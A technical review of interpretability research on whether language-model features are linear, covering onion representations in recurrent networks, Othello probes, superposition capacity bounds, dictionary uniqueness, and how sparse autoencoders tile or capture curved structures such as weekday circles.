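- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but they were at most about 6 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by less than two minutes. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
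- **Uncertainty between two days.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle and left its angle close to that of one of the two days.
- **Differences in context.** In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together, and removing this shift left seven distinct clusters.

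The weekdays therefore seem to be seven separate points arranged in a circle, which weakens the case for treating the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. Someone who prefers one-dimensional features could describe it as seven features that never occur together and have overlapping directions. Olah suggested that points between familiar values, such as midnight on Tuesday, can have meaning, but this does not seem to hold for weekdays in this model.

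The movement towards the centre, however, fits Olah's requirement about scaling, because the angle identifies the day and the distance from the centre reflects how strongly the text indicates that day.

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. They found low sensitivity to small changes around each weekday, but are unsure how reliably this identifies the activations that a model normally uses. Even so, a smooth curve through a few averages is not enough to show that a representation is continuous.

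### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A stronger exception comes from recurrent networks, which are not transformers. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and has to store everything it carries forward in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of gated recurrent units to read up to nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. In these units, numbers called gates control how much of the state each new token replaces.

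In the smallest networks, the gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token enters the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the tokens A, B and C have the vectors a, b and c. The state after the sequence A, B, C is then

a + 0.1b + 0.01c.

The largest part is a, so the network outputs A first. It receives A as its next input and removes a from the state, which leaves b as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

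The contributions of the tokens still add, but the representation violates Olah's requirement about scaling. In a linear representation, 0.1a would mean that A is only weakly present, but here it means that A is the second token. No direction represents "A in second place", so a dictionary of directions could at best list the tokens without their order.

To test this, Csordás and colleagues changed tokens in the stored sequence and checked whether the network repeated the altered version. They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled according to position.

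| Size of the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Scaling by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two linear methods almost always fail in the smallest networks, while the method based on scale usually works. The scale method also works in the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. Further evidence comes from the networks with 64 dimensions, where a probe that removed each token before reading the next succeeded almost perfectly, while linear and ordinary non-linear probes could not read the whole sequence at once.

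Lack of space is a likely reason the network uses an onion representation. It would need nearly 300 directions in 64 dimensions to give every combination of token and position its own direction, whereas an onion representation needs only 30, one for each token.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they also store many features in relatively few dimensions, but they did not test this. Normalisation would not prevent it, because rescaling the whole vector leaves the relative sizes of its parts unchanged. However, a transformer can use attention to retrieve earlier tokens individually, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector. An onion representation also only works for reading items in a fixed order. For now, onion representations are evidence that neural networks can learn non-linear features, but only weak evidence that large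 language models do.

### The choice of variable in a board-game model

The Othello model seemed non-linear because researchers first looked for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues introduced this kind of model in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) and found that non-linear probes could read the board position accurately, while linear probes did poorly. Changing the represented position also affected the model's moves in some cases, so the model seemed to use a non-linear representation of the board.

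Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes succeed if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. They could also control the model's behaviour by adding simple vectors to its activations.

The colour of a piece depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

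| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" | Black | White |
| "Yours" | White | Black |

If a model has one direction for whether a disc belongs to the player to move and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe for the disc's colour can get at most three of the four combinations right. A non-linear probe can combine the two directions and get all four. The non-linear probes of Li and colleagues therefore found real information about the board, but the non-linear step was in the probe.

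In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found that seven other language models trained on Othello also learn the board's layout and represent it in similar ways. This strengthens the evidence that such models represent the board, but it does not show whether they all do so linearly.

A researcher could make the same mistake with the calendar questions. If they looked for a circle of months at the last token in layer 18 of Llama, they would find nothing clear, even though the model has already computed the answer as an ordinary number. For onion representations, Csordás and colleagues had more evidence than failed linear probes, because they also found a non-linear description that let them change the stored tokens.

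## Mathematical results on storing and recovering linear features

The experiments so far test whether particular quantities have linear representations. Other researchers assume that every activation is a sum of feature directions, then work out how many features could be stored and whether anyone could recover them.

### How many features fit into an activation

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation equals Az, where z lists the strengths of m features and the columns of the matrix A are their directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can also recover each strength from the activation. If the columns of a matrix B are the probes, BᵀAz must differ from z by less than a tolerance ε in every entry. Accessibility matters because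 neurons in the next layer read the activation in much the same way.

Suppose that at most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If any method of reading is allowed, classical results in compressed sensing give a sufficient number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). For linear probes and a fixed tolerance, Garg and colleagues prove that:

- a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough;
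- at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary, provided that ε is greater than √5 × k^1.5/√m.

The proviso is mild. With a million features and ten active at once, it only excludes tolerances below about 0.07.

To prove that k² log m dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose the directions at random. If the dot product of every two directions is smaller than ε/k, then k active features together disturb any reading by less than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, random directions meet this requirement in

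d = (2k²/ε²) × (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

dimensions. For the lower bound, they show that if d is too small, at least one probe must overlap substantially with 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, the errors add up to more than ε.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa fixes the combination, draws the directions at random, and accepts a small probability δ of failure. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, and without noise it is enough to have

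d = (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ).

The table compares the two formulas for a 1% chance of failure and a tolerance of 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one.

| Features | Active at once | Dimensions enough for every combination | Dimensions enough for one given combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 25,800 | 1,530 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 36,800 | 2,080 |
| 1 million | 20 | 103,200 | 3,060 |

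Multiplying the total number of features by a thousand increases the number of dimensions needed by less than 50%, but doubling the number of features active at once doubles or quadruples it. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total.

Vompa's figures fit within the residual streams of current models, and a model rarely has to handle the worst possible combination of features. But the proof assumes that feature directions are random and independent, and training may give related features, such as "Christmas" and "December", similar directions. Related features also tend to occur together, so interference may be greatest in common cases. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

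Adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not help much. For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any probe that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum, as long as k is below √m. This covers single neurons and the encoders of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the one that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both readings are exact even though the stored directions are only 45 degrees apart. The encoder and decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder feature can differ for the same reason, without either being wrong.

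These results all concern capacity and do not show how a model computes with what it stores. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer can compute only one weighted sum per neuron, so it cannot read millions of features individually.

### Whether the list of features is unique

If two quite different dictionaries could describe the same activations equally well, neither would have a strong claim to be the model's own. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which this cannot happen. They write the activation for a text x as

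f(x) = Az(x),

where A has M directions of length one, and z(x) lists M strengths, none of them negative and at most K above zero. They also assume that:

- the directions are sufficiently distinct, so that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries;
- the inputs are rich, so that for every set of K features, the texts that activate only those features have strengths too varied to fit into any finite number of smaller subspaces.

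Suppose that a second dictionary, whose directions are equally distinct, also reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that it must use at least K active directions on some text. If it has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K on some text. If it has M directions and uses at most K per text, it is the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. For example, with a million features and at most 50 active per text, a dictionary with 999,999 directions would need at least 100 active directions on some text.

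Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". To prove the theorem, they link each true direction to the directions in the second dictionary that rebuild it. If no text needs 2K directions, each true direction can be matched to a different entry in the second dictionary, which must therefore have at least M entries.

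The theorem does not show that any real model has such features, and it does not rule out larger dictionaries with K or more active directions. The assumption about rich inputs is demanding, because every combination of K features must occur. The ten features for Haiku's character count do not satisfy it, since the features for 20 and 120 characters are never active together. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that those ten are the only correct way to divide the curve.

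A real dictionary probably has fewer directions than the model has features. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a recovery theorem. Let pᵢ be the proportion of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these proportions over all but the m most common features. A dictionary of m directions, with the right K and close to the smallest possible error, recovers every feature for which

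pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The theorem requires, among other things, that no feature always accompanies another, although a second version allows for features in a hierarchy. The guarantee is weak. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 32 times as long is sure to recover less than six times as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more.

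They tested three predictions of the theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They used sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions.

- **Common features should persist in larger dictionaries.** About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-direction dictionary for Gemini, and 69% for Nemotron, had a match in all five larger ones. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of up to about 46 degrees.
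- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match, compared with at most 15% for principal components.
- **Broad features that disappear in larger dictionaries should return in still larger ones.** At 512 directions, a feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". At 2,048 directions this fell to 24%, because another direction combined "a" with "ab". At 131,072 it was back to 95%.

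The fall in the middle went away when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use more directions per text. The broad feature may therefore have disappeared mainly because too few directions could be active.

These results are evidence against the view that the features in a dictionary depend mostly on its size and training data. They are weaker evidence for a unique underlying list of features, because a sizeable share of the directions had no match, and other researchers have found that dictionaries can differ even between training runs on the same data. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the residual streams of language models.

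### When sparse autoencoders shrink or lose features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They model the activation as Wx, where x lists the features' true strengths and the columns of W are their true directions. Each feature is independently absent with probability S. They study a simplified sparse autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no constants or sparsity penalty.

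They argue that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error when the overlapping ones form opposite pairs or regular shapes such as a triangle. The recovered strengths are then ReLU(WᵀWx), and they can be badly wrong:

| Arrangement of three directions | True strengths | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One separate, two opposite each other | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Triangle, 120 degrees apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

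In the first case, the strongest feature shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 and is no longer the strongest. In the second, two of the three features vanish.

The training loss may not reveal the problem. If e is the error in the strengths, the rebuilt activation is off by We. The squared error in the activation therefore differs from the squared error in the strengths by

eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e,

where I is the identity matrix. In the first example, e is (0, 0.8, 0.8). The two errors lie along opposite directions and cancel, so the reconstruction error is zero even though the squared error in the strengths is 1.28.

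As S approaches 1, almost every activation contains at most one feature, and the recovered strengths become exact. Cui and colleagues prove this for the case where no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The ReLU then removes all the false readings, as in the triangle with a single active feature. This requires extreme sparsity. With 200 features, only about 40% of activations contain at most one if each feature is present 1% of the time, compared with about 98% if each is present 0.1% of the time. Less sparsity can be enough if features with overlapping directions never occur together.

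A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions with no positive dot products between them, so the theorem's condition on dot products excludes models that store millions of features in a few thousand dimensions. Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment beyond this limit, with 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions. As they expected, each sparse autoencoder feature responded to fewer true features when the true features were sparser.

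However, Cui and colleagues' claims about the best solution are too strong. In a plane, four learned directions pointing north, east, south and west can rebuild every activation exactly after a ReLU. If the true directions form a triangle and features often occur together, these four give a lower error than the true ones. The general proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which doesn't guarantee that a solution is the best one. Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique under extreme sparsity when the dictionary has the right length. But if the true directions are north, east, south and west, turning all four by 45 degrees still gives perfect reconstruction. A sparsity penalty would favour the true directions here. These counterexamples worsen the outlook for recovery, because without such a penalty an autoencoder may not find the right directions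 at all.

In both examples in the table, the activation doesn't contain enough information to recover the feature strengths. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 along opposite directions give the same activation as strengths of 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell them apart. Peng and colleagues exclude such arrangements by assuming that the directions are sufficiently distinct. This assumption is much of why the two theories differ, so it is important to measure how much features that often occur together overlap in real models.

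As a remedy, Cui and colleagues multiply the error in each entry of the activation by a weight before squaring it, with smaller weights for entries that mix many features. Since the true features are unknown, they estimate the mixing roughly from each entry's variance, treating high variance as a sign of less mixing. On Pythia-160M, this raised a standard interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature is active from a short description, so a higher score doesn't show that the features are the true ones. The weights also depend on the individual entries of the activation, which have no special significance in a residual stream. No weighting can help in the example with opposite directions, because the reconstruction error there is already zero.

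If the activation contains the information, a better encoder might recover it. Vompa compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with two that correct their estimates over several rounds. On Qwen3-4B, replacing activations with the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100. The increase was only 0.041 with matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution, but it was 0.132 with Vompa's own method after 16 rounds. On a vision model, both methods beat the ordinary autoencoder. Transformers can in principle make similar corrections over several layers, so they may use features that a single linear reading cannot recover.

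### Why unrestricted nonlinear maps explain too little

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that allowing any reading that works, in order to capture features that linear readings might miss, would make one of the main tests of an explanation meaningless.

The test compares a network with a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an invertible map that converts each activation into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They then replace those coordinates with their values from another input, convert the result back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they seem to have found the variable. The character-count substitutions in Haiku were a simple, linear test of this kind.

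Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a network that solves a task passes this test for any algorithm that solves the same task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.

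To illustrate the proof, suppose there are four inputs, and the map gives input 1 the coordinates (1, 1), input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole input, so the value of any variable in the algorithm can be computed from it. Replacing the second coordinate of input 1 with that of input 3 gives (1, 3), which no input produces. The map can therefore convert (1, 3) into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The same is true of all 12 mixed pairs. Because the map itself implements the algorithm, passing the test gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

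The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They trained flexible maps to align Pythia models with an algorithm that first identifies the order of the names. These maps aligned perfectly on new test sentences even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps aligned almost perfectly only for the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's success at the task.

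The map must therefore be restricted somehow, but the theorem does not show that it must be linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they found no principled way to balance the two. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

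Testing on different kinds of input also helps. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A nonlinear description is more convincing if it is simple and still works on new cases. The onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks are a good example, because a single rule about scale was enough to change any token in the stored sequence.

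## How sparse autoencoders represent curved structures

A sparse autoencoder's features are directions, so it can represent a curve only by combining several of them. Different ways of combining them may give the same reconstruction error, but some make the curve much harder for a researcher to notice.

### A circle described by directions

A sparse autoencoder can approximate a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, using a dictionary of n directions evenly spaced around it. If only one feature can be active at a time, the best approximation of a point uses the nearest direction. A point at an angle φ from that direction then has an error of sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two neighbouring directions, where φ is π/n. This maximum error falls from 0.31 with 10 features to 0.03 with 100, but no finite number of features brings it to zero.

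Two neighbouring active features can represent any point between their directions with zero error, because the point is a sum of the two directions with positive strengths. For n = 10, a point halfway between them has a strength of 0.53 on each, and a point a quarter of the way from one to the other has strengths of 0.77 and 0.27.

Even a perfect reconstruction does not show that the points lie on a circle. Suppose the points represent dates in the year. Each of the ten features is active for about 73 days, so a researcher who reads the examples for one feature might label it "spring dates". The researcher cannot tell from that label or the feature's direction that the dates form a loop. To see the loop, the researcher has to find all ten features and notice how their ranges overlap.

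Four directions at right angles can reconstruct the points exactly, as in the counterexample to the claims of Cui and colleagues. The reconstruction error is therefore the same with four features as with ten, but the L1 sparsity penalty is lower with ten. If the points are evenly spread and the reconstruction is exact, the average sum of the strengths for n evenly spaced directions is tan(π/n) divided by π/n, which falls as n grows.

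| Features on the circle | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 10 | 1.034 |
| 24 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 1.0003 |

The sparsity penalty favours more features, although the gain from adding them soon becomes tiny. In practice the reconstruction would not be exact, because exact reconstruction requires feature strengths that peak sharply at each feature's direction, whereas an ordinary encoder's strengths follow a rounded curve.

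### Capture and tiling

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve or surface. It captures the shape if the same small group of features rebuilds every point on it. The group should have no more features than the shape's subspace has dimensions. The features' strengths then work like coordinates, and plotting them would show the shape. An autoencoder tiles the shape if different features cover different parts of it, as the ten character-count features do in Haiku.

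The proposed limit on the size of the group is slightly too strict for ordinary sparse autoencoders, whose feature strengths cannot be negative. With that restriction, two directions can rebuild only the points between them, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three directions, unless a constant shifts the circle to one side.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a condition for capture. Suppose a shape lies in a subspace of k dimensions, and k directions in the dictionary span that subspace. Let μ be the largest dot product, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

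μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the autoencoder rebuilds the shape with a small error, then those k features account for nearly all of the reconstruction. If another group of k or fewer directions could produce the same point, some set of at most 2k directions would contain one that the others could replace. Directions this close to perpendicular rule that out.

The limit on μ is 0.33 for k = 2 and 0.09 for k = 6. Haiku's character count does not meet the k = 6 limit, because any ten directions in a six-dimensional subspace include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 0.27. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions and that an idealised encoder chooses among them, so it shows that capture is possible but not that training leads to it.

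To find out what training does lead to, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes. There were six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each shape had its own randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 features on two million such activations, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once. They found three regimes:

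- With few active features, unrelated shapes share features, and the description of each shape is in pieces.
- With an intermediate number, a compact group of features spans each shape's subspace, which is capture.
- With many, several redundant features are active at every point, and no small group accounts for the shape. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution.

The best number of active features is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked at about four, but the features separated most cleanly into one group per shape at about 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to explain, because four of these shapes need 10.5 dimensions on average. The test was also easier than a real model would be, because all 48 shapes together need only 126 dimensions and could fit into the space without superposition, although their random subspaces overlapped.

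### Curved representations in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine quantities, including colour, temperature, age, weekday and year, mostly with templates such as "They are {age} years old." They trained five kinds of autoencoder on 500 million tokens of ordinary text: L1, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The last two are related to TopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch instead of the number on each token, and Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features.

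For each shape, the researchers chose the features that explained the most variance, one at a time, and measured how well the group reconstructed the shape. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of features that compact capture would need, and none of the five kinds of autoencoder achieved it. Each feature instead reconstructed a small part of the shape, and together the features approximated the whole with considerable redundancy. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the last digit and so were active at ten-year intervals.

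Whether this counts as a failure depends on the concept. If the weekdays in this model are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues found, one feature for each day is a reasonable description, even though it leaves out the order of the days. The criticism is stronger for temperature or colour, because any division into separate features is arbitrary.

Tiling would also affect steering, because strengthening a feature that covers one stretch of a curve moves the activation off the curve rather than along it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features often works poorly. Their suggestion fits the results of Wurgaft and colleagues on straight and curved paths, but nobody has tested it directly on these features.

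### Putting the pieces back together

If the information about a shape is spread over many features, a researcher could try to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping features with similar directions. That method can fail because features that capture a shape may be perpendicular to each other, and features that tile it may point in quite different directions if they cover distant parts of it.

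Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s be 1 for a feature that is active on a token and −1 for one that is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ reflects how often feature i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features go together, or exclude each other, once the model has taken all the other features into account. For example, if the coupling is 0.5, the odds that one feature is active are about 7.4 times as high when the other is active as when it is not. If two features occur together only because both accompany a third, their coupling is zero.

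The sign of the couplings shows how the autoencoder represents the shape. Couplings are positive between features that capture a shape, because they are active together, and negative between features that divide it cleanly, because they exclude each other. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues ignored the sign when forming groups, because a strong coupling of either sign suggests that two features belong to the same shape.

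This method recovered the shapes in the artificial data even outside the capture regime. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning without any labels. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

There is little evidence that the Ising model works better than simpler methods. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three shapes, with three features each. The Ising couplings separated the shapes clearly, but so did the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation both failed. The Ising model also requires much more computation, since a dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs.

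Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many features respond to parts of several shapes, which makes the pattern of co-activation less clear, and the groups can only be as good as the underlying tiling. They think it would be better to develop methods that look for shapes from the start.

### Whether curves could absorb ever more features

In very large dictionaries, tiling could even keep an autoencoder from learning rarer features. If the autoencoder can always reduce its loss a little by dividing a common curve more finely, it may do that instead. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen.

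They treat training as a problem of dividing N dictionary entries among the model's features. The i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means that frequency falls off faster. A feature with n entries contributes a loss proportional to 1/n^β whenever it occurs, so a small β means that extra entries keep helping for a long time. In the best division, one more entry would bring the same gain wherever it went. This gives the i-th feature a number of entries proportional to

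1/i^((1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the entries are spread widely, and the number of features with at least one entry grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, most entries go to a few common curves, and that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would have entries for only five times as many features.

A single curve can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a curve and every other feature needed just one entry. When loss on the curve fell slowly enough as entries were added, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million entries all went to the curve.

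It is unclear whether real dictionaries are like this. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features are active in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The estimate assumes that each dictionary entry corresponds to one real feature. When they trained small autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05. Together, these figures would put real dictionaries in the harmful regime.

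The result changed when the points' distance from zero varied between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, and the autoencoders did not tile the shape. A likely reason is that an encoder uses a fixed threshold to confine a feature to one part of a shape. On the circle with ten directions, a threshold of 0.81 keeps a feature within 36 degrees of its direction if the radius is 1. At radius 2, the same feature would be active up to 66 degrees away, and at radius 0.5 it would never be active.

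Olah's requirement about scaling implies that real features vary in this way, as the weekdays in Llama do. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that curves will not cause the problem in practice. They also looked for direct signs of the problem in Gemma Scope. If thousands of entries covered one low-dimensional curve, many directions would be almost identical to their nearest neighbour, but few in Gemma Scope were. The share was larger in an image model, though some of those entries may just have been duplicates.

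In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, and they conclude that harmful runaway tiling does not occur in this setting. This is evidence against it, but from only one curve in one model. Haiku also has extra features for the same counts at different line widths, so position can still take up additional dictionary entries.

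Ten features for a six-dimensional curve is also close to the limit of two per dimension that Michaud and colleagues found. But their autoencoders learned a positive and a negative direction for each axis, while each of Haiku's features covers one stretch of the curve. Variation in strength may therefore limit the number of features without preventing them from tiling the curve.

### Curvature and reconstruction error

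Curved structures could limit how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, even if large dictionaries keep finding new features. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they measured how quickly reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, and related this rate to the geometry of the activations.

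The researchers' two most important measures are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways activations vary within a small neighbourhood. To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat space to an activation's neighbours and measured how much worse the fit became when they increased the number of neighbours from 30 to 200. On a flat surface, the fit would hardly change.

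Larger dictionaries helped less in layers with higher curvature. In the 9B model, Zaher and colleagues predicted each layer using a formula fitted to the others, and curvature alone accounted for 87% of the variation between layers. The two measures together predicted whole blocks of held-out layers better than any formula based on depth alone, so the relationship does not arise only because later layers are harder.

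The two properties tend to rise together in real models, so the researchers used 150 artificial shapes to separate them. They trained autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 features on each shape, always with 32 features active.

| Property of the shape | Variation explained in the rate of improvement | Variation explained in the error of the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 82% | 23% |
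| Curvature | 9% | 51% |

These figures are for shapes with at least seven dimensions. Intrinsic dimension mainly determines how fast reconstruction improves as the dictionary grows, while curvature mainly determines how much error remains at the end. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat shapes almost perfectly.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the remaining error to geometry: a sum of a few directions always lies in a flat subspace, and a curved shape soon bends out of it. In an appendix, they argue that some of this error would persist even with an infinitely large dictionary. That cannot be right in general, because the error for a circle with one active feature is sin(π/n), which approaches zero as the number of features n grows. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and leave open what happens in the limit.

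In practice, dictionaries cannot get close to this limit. Halving the distance between neighbouring directions takes twice as many directions on a curve, but about 2ᵈ times as many on a shape with d dimensions. Zaher and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension at roughly 15 to 26 in the layers they studied most closely. Even at 15, each halving would need a dictionary about 33,000 times as large. Real activations contain many shapes at once, so these estimates describe the mixture rather than any single concept. Some of the remaining error may come from too little training, since the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained less in proportion to their size.

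### Autoencoders that assume other shapes

These problems partly reflect the design of the autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each design can find only concepts arranged in a way that suits its encoder. A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. Whether a TopK feature is active depends on how the activation's angle to that feature's direction compares with its angles to the other features' directions. The region where the feature is active can therefore take more flexible shapes, but TopK activates the same number of features for every input, which is a poor fit when some concepts have two dimensions and others fifty.

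SpaDE, an alternative sparse autoencoder, compares an activation with stored points instead of directions. Each point corresponds to a feature, which is stronger when the activation is closer to that point. The feature strengths always add up to one, and most are exactly zero. A feature can therefore be active only within a small region, and the number of active features can vary between activations.

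Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some of which could not be separated from the others by a straight line. They scored how well the best single feature picked out each cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an easily separated cluster but at most 0.5 on one that was not, while SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active features than the cluster had dimensions. SpaDE also had the most specific features on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on an image model with ten classes.

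All of these tests used concepts that exclude each other, such as nouns and verbs in an artificial grammar. Language model activations usually combine many concepts, and SpaDE does much worse on them. Bhalla and colleagues, two of whom helped design SpaDE, found that it explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, while the five standard kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained at least 84%.

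A design based on stored points needs a separate point for each combination of concepts. Suppose an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month. A dictionary of directions can represent the two separately with at most 7 + 12 = 19 entries. Stored points would have to cover every combination, such as a Monday in June, which takes 7 × 12 = 84 points. None of these points lies on the circle of weekdays or the circle of months. With more concepts, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

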